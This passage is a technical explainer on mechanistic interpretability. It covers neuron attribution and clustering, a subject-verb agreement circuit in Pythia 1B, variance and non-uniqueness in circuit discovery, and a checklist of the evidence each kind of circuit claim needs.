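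Arora and colleagues chose 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the 20 web passages that most activated each one. They then calculated how much of the input attribution came from the eight preceding tokens. These tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers, and their share shrank with depth. This may help explain why Neuron to Graph, which looks for the shortest sufficient context, worked best in early layers.

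On the output side, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a correct next token was more than half of the time at an earlier position than the prediction. Both results exclude the start-of-text marker, which gets most of the input attribution in later layers. Like the graphs, the profiles miss words that matter only because they change where a head attends.

### Grouping neurons by both profiles

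ADAG next sorts the neurons into groups automatically. For each pair of neurons, it calculates the cosine similarity of their input profiles and of their output profiles, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × input similarity × output similarity / (input similarity + output similarity)

If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, their combined similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons therefore need similar inputs and similar outputs to get a high score. If they respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, their similarity is zero. ADAG averages the similarities over all the prompts where both neurons appear, then groups the neurons using spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a network into groups. The researchers choose the number of groups by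 hand.

With 64 groups for the questions about state capitals, essentially no two neurons in the same group had completely opposite effects on the candidates. Three standard clustering methods produced such pairs 10% to 23% of the time. Mixing opposite neurons would make a group hard to describe, and their effects would partly cancel when someone steered it.

ADAG then produces separate descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs. For inputs, it reuses the models of Choi and colleagues, but highlights the tokens that caused the activation rather than the tokens where it occurred. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the candidate next tokens with their contributions and writes a description. The same model then predicts the contributions from the description alone, and the score is again the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

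Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had sorted by hand for the Texas circuit:

| Group | Inputs: automatic | Inputs: expert | Outputs: automatic | Outputs: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| State | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| Say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
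| Average of all eight | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

The two kinds of description were equally good for inputs, but the automatic ones were much better for outputs. Part of this advantage may come from selection, because each automatic score is the best of 20 attempts. The correlations also cover only a small set of similar questions, so a description with a high score may not apply to other text.

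### Checking the groups

The researchers also set each of the 64 automatic groups to zero and recorded the model's answers. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%, and most of these removals barely changed this. Removing the "capital city first token" group made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Both results fit the groups' names and resemble the effects of steering in the hand-sorted circuit.

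In a more useful case, the description of a group's output suggested a plausible cause of a mistake, and removing that group supported it. The model seems to get a question wrong whose correct answer is Atlanta, since it gave "Georgia" about 63% and "Atlanta" about 34% when the researchers removed groups that hardly mattered. Removing a group named "state name bias" put "Atlanta" ahead of "Georgia", 43.6% to 34.0%.

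The names are less reliable. A third model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes them by summarising the two descriptions, and the paper lists the same numbered group as "western state capitals" in one table and "Montana capitals" in another. Some of the longer descriptions are also confused, such as one that mentions "Rapids" (presumably from Cedar Rapids in Iowa) "in relation to NYC". When a name disagrees with the profile behind it, the profile is better evidence.

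## Testing whether a claimed set of neurons is right

A set of neurons can have a high faithfulness score and convincing descriptions and still be the wrong explanation of a prediction. It might fit only the prompts used to find it, or ablating it might damage the model so broadly that almost any prediction would change. Different errors need different checks. It makes sense to run them roughly in this order, since there is little point in rewording prompts for a set that fails on the original wording:

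1. Test the set on held-out prompts, which played no part in finding it. A set that fits accidents of the original prompts will score worse on new ones.
2. Test necessity by ablating the set and leaving the rest of the model alone. If the answer survives, either the neurons don't matter or the model can make up for their loss, for example through self-repair.
3. Test sufficiency by ablating everything else. This catches a set that contains only part of the mechanism.
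4. Repeat both tests with random sets of the same size from the same layers. This catches an effect that almost any neurons in those layers would have.
5. Repeat them with a second kind of ablation, in case the result comes from the replacement values.
6. Reword the prompts, in case the set handles one sentence pattern and not the whole task.
7. Ablate the set on unrelated text. If the model gets worse at everything, the neurons aren't specific to the task.
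8. Write down a steering prediction, then test it. An explanation fitted to known results can fail here even if it passed the other checks.

### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B on prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". It reports a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns. The head, in layer 13, carries the subject's number (singular or plural) to the final position, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the logits of singular and plural verbs. Five of those eight make the correct verb less likely.

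The researchers found most of the neurons with RelP, added a few by hand, and dropped three that made little difference. Choices like these can easily overfit a circuit to the prompts used to build it. The researchers built the circuit with 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on another 192, but both sets used the same 16 subject nouns. The circuit's sufficiency was 82% in a harder test with 13 new nouns and 85% in another with 36 new pairs of verb forms, compared with 83% originally, so the circuit doesn't depend on particular words.

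For necessity, they set the circuit's activations to their averages over the training sentences. This reduced the correct verb's lead in log probability from 3.48 to 0.76:

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

For sufficiency, they gave the circuit its activations from the partner sentence, where the subject has the other number. A complete reversal would take the lead from 3.48 to −3.48, and the circuit took it to −2.29:

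sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

Doing the same to the head and all 114,688 neurons in the layers and positions searched gave 83% and 88%, so the head and the 18 neurons alone have nearly as much effect.

These two tests are not fully independent. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, a neuron's average activation is about halfway between its singular and plural values. If the output changed linearly with the neurons' activations, the two scores would be identical.

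A better test of sufficiency changes the neurons outside the circuit. Yao and colleagues did this within the area they had searched, replacing those neurons' activations with ones from random other sentences. The correct verb's lead was 3.68 when the other sentence's subject had the same grammatical number and 3.54 when it had the opposite number, so the remaining neurons in that area carry little information about number. The researchers acknowledge that a second attention head and some neurons at the preposition, both outside that area, also carry part of the signal.

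### Comparing with random neurons

Yao and colleagues report no comparison with random neurons. Such a comparison would be useful because the attention head alone has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%. Adding 18 random neurons to the head would probably change these scores very little, so the chosen neurons add about 11 percentage points to necessity and 15 to sufficiency. These gains understate the neurons' role because the ten subject neurons act largely through the head. In a separate test without the head, about 31 neurons at the subject were enough to reach at least 50% on both measures.

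The random neurons used for comparison should come from the same layers as the claimed set, because some layers matter for almost every prediction. When the researchers replaced the output of the whole first MLP block at the subject with its average, the loss on the correct verb rose by 0.82. The same change in layer 5 lowered it by 0.01. A set with many first-layer neurons could therefore have a larger effect than random neurons from layer 5 without having any specific role in agreement.

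A set has about a 1% chance of doing better than all of 100 random sets by luck. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies this kind of comparison to six published circuits. Two, including the one for sentences about John and Mary, were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. But removing a published circuit did not always do more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size, so necessity and sufficiency need separate comparisons.

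A harder comparison would use other neurons that are just as active on the prompt.

### Changing the ablation and the wording

The agreement circuit also shows why a second kind of ablation is useful. One of its subject neurons, in layer 9, has an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns and −0.11 on singular ones. Mean ablation sets it to roughly 1.7, which removes about half of the plural signal on "The keys" but adds a plural signal on "The key". Zero ablation would hardly affect the neuron on "The key". All ten subject neurons have this pattern, so they might prove necessary for plural subjects but not for singular ones under zero ablation. The published necessity score averages over plural and singular subjects.

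A clearer limit is that the circuit's sufficiency fell to 42% when Yao and colleagues put an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". It stayed between 81% and 88% when they added adjectives or an opening phrase such as "At the office", and was between 78% and 89% on three other sentence types and 82% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. In the sentences with an adverb before the verb, the model still strongly preferred the right verb, but swapping the circuit's activations no longer reversed that preference.

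The researchers suspect that the neurons at the final position work only immediately after a noun. They suggest keeping the earlier part of the circuit and searching for other neurons that do the same job after an adverb. If the same subject neurons also matter in that case, that would support their explanation. Without this test, someone might have concluded that these 18 neurons handle agreement in general.

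### Unrelated text and steering predictions

The paper reports no test of the circuit on unrelated text. One could ablate the 18 neurons at every position in ordinary documents and compare the rise in loss with the rise from ablating random neurons. The test should also include related tasks, to avoid mislabeling Llama's shared addition neurons as "weekday neurons".

The paper also does not report a steering prediction made in advance, although it contains enough detail for one. A neuron in layer 14 promotes "are", "were" and "have", and its activation averages 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones. One could predict that setting it to 2.88 after a singular subject will make plural verbs more likely relative to singular ones, including verbs not used in the search, and will have little effect on the choice between "are" and "were". If tense changed as much as number, the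 description of the neuron would be wrong or incomplete.

A prediction should include the size of the intervention and name the expected new answer. "The model will fail" is too easy to fulfil.

### What 16 neurons recover early and late in training

Pythia 1B learned agreement very early. It chose the right verb for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and in 94.8% at the end. But the circuit kept changing. Reaching 50% necessity and sufficiency took about 555 subject neurons at step 2,000 and about 31 at the end. The most important attention head also changed, from one in layer 15 to the one in layer 13.

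To measure how concentrated the mechanism was, Yao and colleagues started with the attention heads that mattered at each stage. They added the 1,024 highest-scoring neurons and recorded the improvement, then calculated how much of it the top 16 provided by themselves. If the heads scored 60%, adding all 1,024 neurons raised this to 90%, and adding only 16 raised it to 75%, the top 16 would account for 15 / 30 = 50% of the gain. These are the actual results:

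| Training step | How the neurons were scored | Share of gain in necessity | Share of gain in sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Direct | 12.2% | 17.8% |
| 2,000 | Total | 10.8% | 16.2% |
| 143,000 | Direct | 51.7% | 64.6% |
| 143,000 | Total | 54.9% | 66.3% |

"Direct" scoring stops the gradient at all other MLP blocks, while "total" scoring lets it pass through them. The choice barely affects the result. All 18 neurons in the final circuit are in the top 35 of both rankings, and the rankings share 42 of their top 50 neurons, though only 356 of their top 1,024.

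The trend also appeared in ten versions of Pythia 410M trained with different random seeds. All ten needed fewer subject neurons at the end than at step 2,000, although one that became unstable late in training still needed 255. The count did not always fall steadily, and it depended on the score threshold. With a threshold of 70% instead of 50%, the count for Pythia 1B rose again at the last checkpoint.

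### The required faithfulness can change which circuit is smaller

In September 2026, Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared two versions of GPT-2 Small. Both received the same additional training text, but one also had to cope with small, deliberately harmful changes to its token embeddings, a method called adversarial training. Both got more than 99% of the sentences about John and Mary right. The number of edges needed to reproduce this behaviour depended on the required faithfulness:

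| Required faithfulness | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a 70% threshold, the standard model has the smaller circuit, but at 95% its circuit is eight times larger than the other model's. The standard model scores better on a measure based on the area under the faithfulness curve, 0.87 to 0.60.

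The results at high faithfulness are more dependable. When Elimadi repeated the training on other text, the adversarially trained model again needed fewer edges at 90% and 95%, but this time it also needed fewer at 70%. Elimadi considers anything below 85% a partial subgraph, not a circuit, which would rule out the comparison at 70%. The edge counts come from a coarse series of sizes, so equal counts in the table could hide real differences.

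The experiment counted edges between attention heads and MLP blocks, but the same problem applies to neurons. In one model, 50 neurons might produce most of a logit difference and thousands of weak ones the rest, while in another, 500 neurons might contribute more evenly. Any claim that one circuit is smaller than another should therefore include both sizes at several levels of faithfulness.

### Why the same search finds different circuits

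Researchers often take two different circuits as evidence of two different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this inference with a copying task. The model reads a series of random words, later sees the beginning of the series again, and should predict the word that came next the first time. The words came from one of four frequency ranges or from a mixture, which gave five input conditions. Three separate samples per condition in each of five Pythia models yielded 75 circuits.

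Each circuit outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of edges. This is a low bar, because randomly chosen edges need not form a connected path through the model. The more informative comparison is between the circuits themselves. Their overlap is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either one:

| Model | New sample, same word frequency | Different word frequency |
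|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 |

At an overlap of 0.39, two circuits with 1,000 edges each have only about 560 in common. Nearly all of this variation comes from drawing a new sample, and very little from changing the word frequency. Yet the circuits kept 99.0% to 101.7% of their original accuracy on one another's samples.

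The edges that appeared at only one word frequency did not seem to be specialised for it. Adding them to the edges common to all five conditions improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

Redundant routes can explain why the search finds different circuits in different samples. Suppose a signal can travel from one attention head to another through either of two MLP blocks. In one sample, the search removes the first route because the second still works, and must then keep the second. In a new sample, the second route might have a slightly smaller measured effect, so the search removes that one instead. The two circuits then differ even though both are parts of the same mechanism.

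The tests can also detect real differences between mechanisms. The researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules used different components. The circuits for the two rules differed in both their edges and their behaviour.

The overlap figures don't apply directly to neurons, because an MLP block contains thousands of them and two circuits can share a block while relying on different neurons inside it. But neurons can also replace one another, like the six in Llama that promote words starting with a vowel, so a neuron search can choose among them just as arbitrarily. It therefore makes sense to repeat the search on several samples, keep the neurons that appear in most runs, and test each set on the other samples before claiming that the mechanisms differ.

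The experiment also shows how much a score can depend on whether the test checks the selected edges. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, raised the shared core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. The test of Arora and colleagues' neuron graphs apparently did not check the edges.

### How much attribution varies

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the scores behind such circuits vary. With exact patching in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect, and with attribution patching it was often larger than the average. When the standard deviation equals the average, averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of 10% of the average effect, so two edges whose true effects differ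 by 5% could easily swap places in the ranking.

To test how stable circuits are, the researchers used bootstrapping, drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and running the whole search on each. Across three models and three tasks, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. This is below the 0.8 that the researchers tentatively propose as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

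The overlap was higher, at 0.80, when they paraphrased the prompts instead. But the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement, so the two averages cover different tasks and don't show that rewording matters less than resampling.

The search settings can matter even more. For a task about comparing years in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 28 edges and another produced one of 10. The circuits disagreed with the full model on almost the same share of prompts, 19% and 20%, but they shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086.

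Better scoring can remove some of this variation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used conductance, the form of integrated gradients that follows how each activation changes along the path. Circuits found from different samples then overlapped at least as much as with the usual shortcut, and often more.

Circuits found with conductance still differed between sentence patterns. In GPT-2 Small, the agreement circuits fell into two groups with almost no edges in common. Low overlap alone could again reflect redundant paths, but Wu and colleagues also describe a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence and singular verbs when they patched it into another. This is only one case, but it is a good reason to test steering on several sentence patterns before relying on it.

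Faithfulness can be extreme on a single prompt. On one agreement prompt, it was within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1 with a 31-edge circuit, but about 80 away from it with a larger circuit. Such extreme scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's preference barely changed between the two versions of the sentence, so the formula divided by a number close to zero.

### When several explanations are correct

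More data can make an estimate less noisy, but it can't help us choose between explanations that fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

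This network contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, which gives about 45,500 explanations in total. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the typical number of explanations from 38 to 910,000, and every network had more than one.

This is weaker evidence about language models than it may seem. The networks had more neurons than the task needed, and a circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right outputs by itself, even if the full network would have worked without it. Requiring that the circuit also be necessary would rule out some of the 85. Training a network on up to four functions at once also reduced the number of explanations, and a language model has to learn far more than four functions. Still, the 75 copying circuits show that larger models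 can also have many circuits that work about equally well.

Any set of neurons that works reliably may be good enough for changing a model's behaviour. The choice of set matters more when someone wants to know whether the model took a particular hidden step, because one successful explanation might include the step and another might not.

### The evidence each claim needs

The evidence has to match the claim. These are minimum requirements, and all of the tests should use held-out prompts:

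| Claim | Least evidence needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| These neurons affect the prediction | Ablating them changes it more than ablating random sets from the same layers | Random sets have as large an effect |
| The model needs these neurons | The answer is lost under two kinds of ablation | The answer survives one of them |
| These neurons are enough | Faithfulness near 1 with everything else ablated, under two kinds of ablation | Faithfulness falls sharply under one of them |
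| They handle the task in general | Similar scores with new words and sentence patterns | A rewording that the model handles correctly without them |
| They are specific to the task | Little change on unrelated text and related tasks | Similar damage elsewhere |
| They are the only such set | Repeated searches find nearly the same neurons, and no alternative set works | A largely different set works equally well |
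| Two tasks use different mechanisms | Each task's circuit fails on the other task | The circuits are interchangeable |
| One model has a smaller circuit | It is smaller at several levels of faithfulness | The order reverses at another level that matters |
| A neuron has a particular role | A steering prediction written beforehand comes true | The output changes in a different way, or not at all |
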